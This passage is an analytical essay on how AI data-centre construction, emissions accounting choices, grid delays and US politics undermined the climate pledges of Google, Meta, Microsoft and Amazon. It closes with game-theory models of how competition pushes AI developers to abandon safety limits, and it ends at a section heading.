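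Critics have accused Google of using such choices to mislead the public. Computer Weekly's *Google slams claims it’s ‘misleading’ the public with its GHG emissions data* reports a calculation by the Kairos Fellowship, an advocacy group, that Google's emissions rose by 1,515%, or 21.9 million tonnes, between 2010 and 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about 23 million tonnes, nearly twice Google's ambition-based figure for that year. Franz Ressel, the group's lead researcher, argued that market-based figures use clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Google replied that the analysis "distorts the facts", that it calculates its emissions under the GHG Protocol with outside assurance, and that the Science Based Targets initiative has validated its target.

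Neither side's argument settles the matter. The Kairos comparison begins ten years before Google's pledge, so the 1,515% figure mostly reflects the company's growth and is weak evidence of whether it is keeping that pledge. Google's reply defends its full emissions inventory well, but the company measures progress toward its target using a smaller total that it has adjusted itself.

Meta's total emissions for 2025 were 21.7 million tonnes by the location-based method, nearly twice the market-based total. The location-based total rose by about 39% from 2024, while the market-based total rose by 45%. Market-based counting removes almost all of Meta's reported electricity emissions. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives its 2024 scope 2 emissions as 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method and 5.97 million tonnes by the location-based method.

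Meta's promise of net zero for its own operations depends on market-based counting. In 2024 its scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions came to about 49,000 tonnes, and it applied just enough carbon-removal credits to cover them, 50,000 tonnes. Counted by location, the same operations emitted about 6 million tonnes, 120 times the amount the credits covered. Meta's location-based scope 2 emissions had more than doubled since 2020, the year its promise took effect.

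Companies can report very different market-based emissions for similarly polluting electricity. Microsoft's market-based scope 2 emissions for its 2025 fiscal year were about 2,000 times Meta's for 2024. Yet when measured by location, both companies' electricity caused about 0.32 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, and Microsoft used only twice as much. Meta's contracts may well have led to new wind and solar farms, which the location-based figure doesn't count in its favor. But Microsoft missed its goal of near-zero operational emissions in the year it adopted a stricter method, while Meta kept a similar promise under a method that allowed it to count nearly all its electricity as clean.

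According to Trellis, the proposed revision of the GHG Protocol's scope 2 rules would introduce hourly matching. A company that now matches 100% of its electricity use over the year could then have to report millions of tonnes of emissions for the same electricity, and it would appear to have broken a promise it had kept under the old rules.

### Avoided emissions

Google estimates that it avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, which is seven times its ambition-based footprint in 2019. Brandt defines avoided emissions as the difference between what Google emitted and what it would have emitted if it had taken no action. Those actions include normal operations, such as using more efficient hardware and software. Google had good reason to do much of this even without a climate pledge, since efficient machines cost less to run.

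A large figure for avoided emissions doesn't show that a company met its emissions target, because the figure grows with the company. Suppose a firm uses 10 million megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and clean-energy contracts cover three-quarters of its use. It avoids 3 million tonnes and emits 1 million. If it then doubles both its electricity use and its contracts, it avoids 6 million tonnes and emits 2 million. It can report avoiding twice as much as before, but if its target was to halve its original emissions, it now emits four times the target.

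The scenario without any action is also hypothetical, and the company chooses it. Nobody can observe how many data centres Google would have built if its chips had been less efficient. It might have built fewer because each would have cost more to run, in which case the efficiency gains avoided fewer emissions than Google estimates.

Google also claims that nine of its products, including Nest thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped other people cut their emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025. Brandt compares this with Google's own emissions, which were about a third as large. But Google's pledge is to cut its own emissions, which these savings don't reduce.

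### Have the targets lost their meaning?

The most thorough outside criticism of these methods came in the June 2025 *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*, a study by the non-profits NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch. The NewClimate Institute (2025) wrote that technology companies' targets "appear to have lost their meaning" because of soaring energy demand and outdated accounting rules. Carbon Market Watch (2025) blamed the widespread use of market-based figures in reporting both scope 2 and scope 3 emissions.

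Carbon Market Watch's *Tech sector deep dive* (2025) covers Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the five largest technology companies by 2023 revenue, excluding those that mainly manufacture. The Monitor examined 20 companies across all industries it covered. Eco-Business' *Misleading accounting practices and irregular disclosures prompt calls to regulate corporate climate* reports that the Monitor scored them on how they track and disclose emissions, what targets they set, whether they meet the goals for their sector, and what they do about remaining emissions. Using public information, the researchers found that several of the technology companies' plans seemed to address only about half of their projected emissions, though unclear accounting made the gap hard to measure.

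In The Star's *AI data-centre boom could destroy Big Tech's net-zero plans*, Amazon replied that the study "mischaracterizes our data and makes inaccurate assumptions throughout" and cited its seven years of independently audited reporting. Meta declined to comment on the study but said it reports its emissions transparently. Microsoft declined to comment, and Apple and Google did not respond.

Meta and Microsoft include leased data centres that they control in their totals, and Meta lists 3.1 million megawatt-hours of electricity for its leased data centres in 2024. The study's criticism, as reported by The Star, is that both companies leave out data centres run by other companies. This can apply only to capacity that they rent without controlling the site. That category could become large as AI developers rent more computing power from one another.

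The study's main conclusion fits the electricity goals better than the overall targets. Whether a company meets a scope 2 goal can depend on which certificates it chooses to buy, as it did for Microsoft. The overall targets are still informative, because Microsoft's rising emissions would not look like progress towards its 2030 pledge under any of the published methods.

Amazon's complaint about inaccurate assumptions is hard to assess, partly because the company discloses so little. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked the four companies by transparency for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. He placed Meta first, Google and Microsoft roughly level behind it, and Amazon last, because it published the fewest measurements. Amazon does not disclose how much electricity it uses, so outsiders have to estimate the amount to check its claims about clean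 power.

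## Was competition in AI the cause?

Building for AI clearly raised the companies' emissions. For example, almost all of the growth in Google's emissions in 2025 came from its suppliers, mainly suppliers of computing hardware and building materials. It is harder to say why the companies built so much so quickly, and whether they would have kept closer to their pledges if their rivals had not been building too.

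Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began substantially increasing their capital budgets for AI in 2023, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that those four companies and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, with about three-quarters going to AI.

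Race pressure is the extra cost to a company of keeping a limit when rivals gain ground while it holds back. Suppose a cloud company can open a data centre this year on gas power or in two years on clean power. If it had no rivals, waiting would cost it two years of sales, but the customers would still be there at the end. With rivals, it would also permanently lose some customers who sign long contracts elsewhere, and that additional loss is race pressure.

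Four other explanations could account for the same retreat, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Race pressure | Companies build ahead of orders, and give up first the pledges that slow construction |
| Growth in demand | Customers have already ordered the capacity, so a company without rivals would build nearly as much |
| Slow grids and scarce low-carbon materials | Companies order clean power and materials in large amounts, but these arrive late |
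| The political turn in the United States | Retreats begin after the election of November 2024, in many industries, and mostly among American firms |
| Pledges without a workable plan | Companies with no stake in AI often miss their targets too |

### What executives and analysts say about the race

The most direct evidence for race pressure concerns Microsoft's hourly matching goal. According to Bloomberg, the company considered shelving it to remove hurdles "in the race to power data centers". Microsoft was reconsidering only this goal, which can slow construction, and not its looser annual one, as we would expect under race pressure. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the word "race" may be the reporters' own. Companies could also race for electricity without much rivalry in AI, because any group of fast-growing companies would compete for the same grid connections.

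Outside analysts describe the same hurry. In the Associated Press report *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner* (Webber, 2026), Patrick Huang of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie said the companies must use whatever power they can get to stay competitive, and that this increasingly means natural gas. Lori Bird of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called it "a mad rush and a lot of competition for resources". Neither analyst has a missed target to excuse, which makes them more believable than the companies on this point, but they don't have access to the companies' building plans.

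Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been the most open about rivalry. In September 2025 he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be "out of position" if it arrived in three. A company that reasons this way will build before customers have placed orders. The remark was partly against his interest, because it told shareholders that their money might be wasted, but he was also defending a budget that some of them already doubted.

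Zuckerberg's later statements are weaker evidence. In an essay of August 2026, he called AI perhaps "the most competitive industry in history" and argued that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* reports that he used this argument to ask the US government for faster construction and to warn against regulation that would slow American companies. Someone who wants lighter rules has a reason to make the race sound close. Josh Parker, Nvidia's sustainability chief, told the Associated Press that curtailing energy development could make the United States fall behind on AI, but his company also has an interest in the buildout because it sells the chips that go into data centres.

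Most of the other executives don't mention rivals when they explain their emissions. When Axios asked Melanie Nakagawa of Microsoft about gas-powered data centres, she spoke of "speed-to-power challenges" in places where the grid limits the pace of development. Meta's executives wrote in the November 2026 report, quoted by eNCA, that the company's vision "requires building the infrastructure that powers AI". Sundar Pichai of Google told the BBC that the energy needs of AI would affect "the rate at which we were hoping to make progress" (*Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*). These statements show that the companies put speed ahead of their climate targets, but not whether competition was the reason, because a company with no competitors would also want power quickly if it had customers waiting.

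Better evidence of race pressure comes from a rival with no climate pledge. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, runs its Colossus data centres near Memphis on gas turbines, some of which lack clean-air permits. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computing capacity there, and that criticism of the turbines seems not to have harmed SpaceX's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic also rents from companies that do have climate pledges, so a cloud provider that waited for clean power could lose business to a competitor that didn't. The case shows that this risk is real, but not that any company weakened a pledge because of it.

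### Would the companies have built as much without rivals?

Customers have ordered much of the new capacity. S&P Global (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $200 billion in contracted but undelivered services at the end of September 2025, and Google's had one of $155 billion. In March 2026, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. If Amazon had been the only cloud company, it would have had even more orders to fill and a strong reason to build.

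But some of this demand comes from the race itself. S&P Global counts the companies' own use, or "captive" demand, as well as what they sell, and a company uses more of its own capacity when it trains models to keep up with rivals. Outside orders are not independent either. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies invest in AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend much of the money on computing from those same companies. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then orders $10 billion of computing from it. The order appears in the backlog as demand, but the developer may need the computing mainly because a competitor is training a larger model.

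*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls cloud companies' spending "partly defensive", because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the spending is defensive.

*The AI investment race*, a working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, in which case a third of the construction would be excess, or around three times if demand is less elastic, in which case two-thirds would be. The estimate indicates the scale of the excess, but it can't test whether rivalry is the cause, because the model assumes a contest from the start. The efficient amount is also not necessarily what a company without rivals would build.

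Economic theory doesn't settle whether competition raises or lowers emissions. In the *Power Couple* (2026) model, adding a second developer can make both less eager to expand, because extra capability brings in less additional revenue when a rival is expanding too. Developers then become more sensitive to energy costs, and new renewable capacity does more to shift them to clean power. Under some conditions, at least one of them runs entirely on renewables. The two models rest on different assumptions about what the companies are competing for. Rivalry pushes every company to build more if a few winners take most of the market, but it can hold them back if rivals share the revenue. Zuckerberg's remarks about being out of position suggest that at least one of the four companies believes a few winners will take most of the market.

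### Slow grids and new gas plants

The companies prefer to blame the supply of clean energy. Brandt lists long waits to connect to the grid, supply-chain delays and regulatory bottlenecks among the reasons Google's targets are getting harder to reach. Clancy reports that Meta's executives cited queues for connections and permits, and slow progress in supplying low-carbon building materials. Nakagawa told Axios that many sustainability solutions "are not scaling fast enough" to match the growth of AI infrastructure.

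The companies' clean energy purchases support these explanations, though the explanations are also convenient because they place the cause outside the company. The Clean Energy Buyers Association told the Associated Press that technology companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, over a third of everything it had contracted for since 2010. A company that had lost interest in its targets would probably have bought less, even though the contracts also have commercial value.

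Delays in clean power also help explain why the companies turned to gas. A developer can put a gas plant next to a data centre without waiting for a grid connection. Two new gas plants in Wisconsin will help power a Microsoft data centre, and three in rural Louisiana will supply a very large Meta data centre. Webber reports that both companies are paying for solar power elsewhere to compensate. Google plans to buy electricity from a gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, whose operator would capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground.

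Research by the Environmental Integrity Project, a non-profit group that Raimonde and Maxwell cite, suggests that new gas plants for American data centres could soon emit as much as Australia. Investors need about 30 years to recover the cost of a gas plant, so one that opens in 2027 would have to run until about 2057, well after all four companies' net-zero dates. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Webber that nobody would be building these gas plants without the data centres.

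Yet a slow grid is an obstacle only for a company that wants to build faster than the grid allows. Brandt writes that Google's "AI infrastructure buildout is accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". Google decides how fast it builds, even though it has little control over how fast the grid changes. The shortage of clean power therefore explains why rapid construction produced so many emissions, but not why the companies didn't build more slowly. Rivalry may also be part of the reason, since a two-year wait for a grid connection hurts a company more when a competitor can open a gas-powered data center in the meantime.

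### The political turn in the United States

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 made climate pledges more expensive to keep. His administration cancelled grants and permits for wind and solar projects and ordered several coal plants to keep running past their planned retirement. Congress ended federal tax credits for wind and solar starting in July 2026. Rich Powell, who heads the Clean Energy Buyers Association, said many companies had set their goals assuming those credits would continue.

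Companies also came under less pressure from regulators and investors to keep their pledges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules. Funds with an environmental or social theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, according to figures that Raimonde and Maxwell quote. About a quarter of the shareholders in big technology companies have recently voted for better climate disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s.

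If politics matters, companies with no AI data centres should have retreated too, and some did. The clearest case is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks set up in 2021 to cut the emissions they finance. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak and began to lose them after Trump won the election in late 2024. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close it. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law.

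A company can leave a climate alliance and still keep its target, though. In the spring of 2025, Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that Wells Fargo had dropped its net-zero goals while the other five major American banks still had theirs. Most technology companies likewise kept their formal targets but talked about them less, as Google did when it moved its net-zero pledge off its main sustainability page in mid-2025. The timing of Google's change fits the political explanation at least as well as it fits competition in AI.

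Companies outside the AI industry have also retreated from their climate pledges. Walmart acknowledged that it would miss its 2025 emissions target, and Coca-Cola and PepsiCo weakened their targets and changed the baseline years. General Motors formally keeps its goal of selling only zero-emission vehicles by 2035, but in 2026 it backed a weaker fuel-economy rule that would require no further improvement. These cases are evidence against AI as the only cause, but weaker evidence against competition in general, because a carmaker that stops selling petrol cars also risks losing customers to rivals that still sell them.

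Politics can't explain the whole retreat, because some of it came earlier. Walmart made its admission in a 2024 report. Google stopped claiming to be carbon neutral in 2023, and in July 2024, four months before the election, Fortune (2024) quoted a climate-finance executive on companies "having to recalibrate their climate goals". The retreat also wasn't universal. The *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), which surveyed targets set by countries, regions and companies, found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks "remain the exception". Most importantly, a US election doesn't cause a company to buy more servers from Asia, so the political turn probably affected how companies treated their pledges more than it affected their emissions.

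### How often do corporate climate targets fail anyway?

Companies had a poor record on climate targets before the AI boom. The best evidence comes from Jiang, Kim and Lu's *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025). They took 1,041 companies that had reported emissions targets ending in 2020 to CDP, a non-profit disclosure system. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions, then checked what each company had reported by 2021.

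| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Companies replaced some of the 320 targets that disappeared with more ambitious ones for a later year, and seem to have dropped others because they expected to fail. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes the case of Finnair, which didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year came, and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for the vanished targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed theirs. If that share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, fell short.

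Only three of the 88 failures appeared in the news: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. The researchers found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing a target had improved a company's media sentiment and ratings, so a company could benefit from setting a target and face almost no penalty for missing it.

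Three failures did make the news, and in each case the company had admitted the failure in its own sustainability report. Only a third of the failed companies with such reports did so. In the days around the coverage, the shares of Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4%, relative to what the market would predict. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that Meta may be taking a larger risk by openly reconsidering its date than Google took by moving its pledge to an appendix.

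This record makes it less surprising that some technology companies are struggling. About four in ten companies missed their targets or stopped reporting on them, even though the targets were much easier than net zero, averaging a 24% cut and not having to include suppliers. Still, two of the study's results suggest that the technology companies' trouble is unusual. Information technology was among the four sectors that met their targets most often, and companies with more media coverage of their emissions also did better. Microsoft had both advantages, while Google had only the second because the study's industry classification puts its parent company under communication services. The companies that failed in the study had cut their emissions by less than the successful ones, but the four technology companies have increased theirs by more than half since they made their pledges, a larger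 rise than poor planning alone would usually produce.

The pledges lacked a plan for rapid growth. Jay Dietrich, who researches AI sustainability at the Uptime Institute and once led emissions goal-setting at IBM, told the Associated Press that in 2020 companies could hardly have projected today's energy needs, because much of the equipment for training AI models was only just appearing. By 2023, he said, they "had a pretty good idea" that those needs would grow quickly. So the original mistake is understandable, but the companies had several years to slow construction, change their plans or tell the public that the targets no longer fitted the business.

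Their language changed instead. The Express Tribune's *AI and cloud boom spark 'climate strategy crisis' for tech giants* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that "the moon has gotten further away". Meta now calls its 2030 goals "big bets". Thomas Day, who co-wrote the NewClimate Institute's study of the industry, summed up the companies' new attitude as "we're really not sure, but we'll get there somehow". Dietrich thinks the largest companies should still be able to afford enough renewable energy and offsets to be carbon neutral. Carbon neutrality is an easier standard than net zero, but if he is right, cost alone doesn't explain why they are so far behind.

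### Apple as a comparison

Of the large technology companies, Apple came closest to staying out of the construction boom. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* describes its AI investment as relatively cautious, with no comparable jump in capital spending. Apple also has a 2030 climate target, carbon neutrality across its products and supply chain, and said in April 2025 that its emissions were more than 60% below their 2015 level. Emissions at the four companies that built AI data centres rose steeply over roughly the same years.

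The comparison supports the view that AI construction raised emissions, but Apple differs from the others in too many ways for the comparison to show much about rivalry. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so its emissions come largely from the factories that make them, and it can cut those emissions by using recycled metals or pressing suppliers to buy clean power. Its device sales have grown far more slowly than the cloud companies' use of electricity. It measures progress from 2015, several years earlier than the others. If Apple rents computing for AI from another company, most of the construction takes place on that company's land and is recorded in that company's accounts. The NewClimate Institute's study criticised Apple's climate strategy along with the others'.

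Apple shows that competition in AI doesn't force every large technology company to spend heavily, since it has spent cautiously even though rivals have more advanced AI. But Apple can sell phones while it waits, whereas a cloud company that runs out of computing capacity has nothing more to sell. Competitive pressure is therefore probably much stronger for Amazon, Google and Microsoft than for Apple. Meta doesn't fit this pattern, because it earns its money from advertising and has still built on a huge scale. Zuckerberg's fear of falling behind is a more natural explanation for Meta's spending than customer demand for computing capacity.

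### How much was due to rivalry?

AI construction is the main reason that emissions rose so fast at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and an important one at Amazon, which also runs a delivery business. Slow grids made each new data centre dirtier, and the political turn made it easier to retreat from a pledge. Rivalry probably affected the speed of construction more than its eventual size, because customers wanted much of the capacity anyway. A company has the most reason to choose a gas plant now over clean power in a few years if it expects to lose ground while it waits. It remains uncertain how much the companies would have built without rivals, and we can't determine this from their public statements.

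The companies' internal building plans might show whether competition drove their expansion. Each company presumably has dated forecasts of how much capacity it intends to build, and records of customers' orders. If Microsoft raised its plans soon after Google or Meta announced a larger budget, while its own orders stayed the same, the increase would be a fair measure of the pressure to keep up with competitors. If its plans rose only when orders did, demand would be the better explanation, although researchers would still have to separate out orders from AI developers that were themselves racing to keep up with competitors.

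A rule that slowed every company equally would provide another test. Suppose all four companies were building data centres in a state that stopped approving new gas plants for them, so that each company had to wait two years for clean power. They would still lose sales while they waited, but they would no longer lose customers to a faster rival in the same state. If they accepted the delay and kept to their hourly or net-zero targets there, while continuing to build on gas in states without the rule, rivalry would look like the main cause. If they fought the rule as hard as each would fight a limit on itself alone, the lost sales probably mattered more to them than the rivalry.

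## Why does competition make a company less likely to keep its own limit?

A company can want to keep a limit and still break it if keeping it would mean losing business to a rival. A model with two firms and three numbers shows how this happens and how large a penalty would prevent it.

### A model with two firms

Suppose two AI developers have each promised not to release a model until it has passed a long series of safety tests. Keeping the promise delays a firm's release and takes staff time, a loss of c to that firm. It also brings a benefit b to both firms, because an accident at either one would damage public trust in the whole industry. If only one firm keeps the promise, it loses customers worth L (the race pressure) to its faster rival.

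Let b = 3 and c = 2. The table gives a firm's payoff in every case, first without race pressure and then with L = 2.

| The firm | Its rival | Payoff to the firm | If L = 0 | If L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | Keeps it | 2b − c | 4 | 4 |
| Breaks it | Keeps it | b + L | 3 | 5 |
| Keeps it | Breaks it | b − c − L | 1 | −1 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without race pressure, a firm does better by keeping the limit whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. With L = 2, it does better by breaking the limit in both cases, earning 5 instead of 4 if the rival keeps it and 0 instead of −1 if the rival breaks it. So both firms break the limit and earn nothing, although each would have earned 4 if both had kept it. Both firms still care about safety as much as before, since b and c haven't changed.

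A firm that keeps the limit gains b and pays c. It also gives up L, either by losing customers to a rival that breaks the limit or by not taking them from a rival that keeps it. It therefore keeps the limit only if b is at least c + L. Here b is 3 and c + L is 4, so a penalty of c + L − b = 1 for breaking the limit would make the firm indifferent, and a real penalty should be slightly larger. Such a penalty raises each firm's payoff from 0 to 4, and if it works, no firm has to pay it.

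The penalty has to apply to both firms. If only one firm faced it, that firm would keep the limit and lose 1, while its rival broke the limit and gained 5. A company may therefore oppose a rule that applies only to it but support the same rule if it applies to everyone. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the university's public policy school, suggests that AI companies' calls for regulation may be sincere, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

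Firms can also fail to keep a worthwhile limit without any race pressure. If b were only 1.5, a firm that kept the limit would give up 2 and gain 1.5, so it would break the limit even with L = 0. The two firms together would gain 3 if it gave up that 2, but each firm ignores the benefit to the other.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two problems with a model in which three labs decide how much of their computing to spend on making their AI more capable. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

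| Case in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize, Gan's counterpart to L, closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if each lab first has to count all the harm its own research could do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would move at the assumed speed. The numbers show how the two problems make each other worse, but they don't measure how strong competition is in the real industry.

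### Promises that depend on what the rival does

A firm can try to resist competitive pressure to drop its limit by promising to keep it for as long as its rival does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

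Such a promise has no effect if the firms choose only once, because a firm that trusts its rival to keep the limit can still earn 5 by breaking it. The promise can work if they face the same choice repeatedly, because if one firm breaks the limit, its rival will stop keeping it too.

Suppose the firms choose every quarter whether to keep the limit, and there is an even chance that the race ends after each quarter. If both keep it, each expects to earn 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or 8 in total. A firm that breaks the limit earns 5 a quarter until its rival notices and breaks it too, and nothing after that. If the rival takes two quarters to notice, the first firm expects to earn 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, which is less than it would earn by keeping the limit. If the rival takes three, the first firm expects 8.75, which is more. Both firms therefore have reason to keep the limit if breaches are discovered within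 six months, but not if discovery takes nine. In a slower race, with a one-in-five chance of ending each quarter, they would still have reason to keep it if discovery took seven quarters.

AI developers can hide a breach for some time, because outsiders usually see a model only when the company releases it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied this problem with two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leading model is too advanced for existing safety methods. If the risk is low, the firms race and no conditional promise can stop them. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace no matter how long they can hide their progress, because a disaster would end their own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, a safe pace lasts only if each firm learns of the other's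 progress soon enough. Otherwise, a firm that cheats can build a lead that its rival can't close by racing in response.

Rivalry creates the middle range. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm that slows down to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α if it slows down alone, but only (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows down too. If the danger, expressed as a rate, lies between these two amounts, the firms gain by slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. The difference between the two amounts, (1 − g)β, corresponds to L.

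Even a small loss can stop a firm from slowing down alone. In an example with a danger of 0.9, the leading firm's payoff falls by only about 1.5% if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, but it still prefers to race from the start.

Faster detection doesn't always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop racing but never restart, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster, even when each would gladly stop if the other did. But if each firm has some doubt that its rival would ever stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make matters worse, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

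### More rivals, and more information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

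Suppose two equally matched teams don't know how skilled anyone is, with μ = 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. The cut also makes disaster more likely if it wins, but it would have won only half the time, so the added risk offsets only half a point of that gain. Both teams therefore make the cut, which leaves them level again but less safe, and they keep cutting until safety reaches one half. A victory is then worth only half as much, so the added risk offsets the whole gain from another cut. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

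The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, each would have won only one time in five, so it has less to lose by being reckless, and the risk rises to 80%. Knowing more about the teams' skill also makes this race more dangerous. If skill matters more, with μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take no risk. By the researchers' formulas, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each knows both teams' skill.

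Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With μ = 10, the formulas give a risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In most later models, more rivals mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe. *The Role of Cooperation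 in Responsible AI Development* (2019) described a less extreme race to the bottom, in which firms might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile.

In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that extra labs don't add danger at a given pace of research. If each new lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

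The models differ on whether one company can lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit itself to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's business, but speed up if it is small. Even when they slow down, one lab's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. The case for leading by example depends on the relative size of the prize, which nobody has measured yet.

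Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if every lab had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would also shift more computing into making their AI more capable.

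*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the 2013 model to races between states in which luck matters as well as skill. In this model, rivals that learn they are far apart tend to compete less hard, while rivals that learn they are close cut corners on safety. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

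During the missile race of the 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its 40. A company that overestimates a rival's unreleased model could rush its own in the same way.

These results don't conflict with the need for quick detection, because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once and so can't use what they learn to punish a cheat. A conditional promise requires firms to know whether a rival has kept its limit, which is different from knowing how good its models are. An outside inspector could in principle report whether a firm kept its limit without revealing how good its models are, though this would be difficult if the limit depended on what a model could do.

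People also respond to rivals in experiments, though the evidence is tentative. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, participants could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, participants didn't behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In a later, exploratory analysis, they were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, had a weaker effect that depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

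### What the two-firm model leaves out

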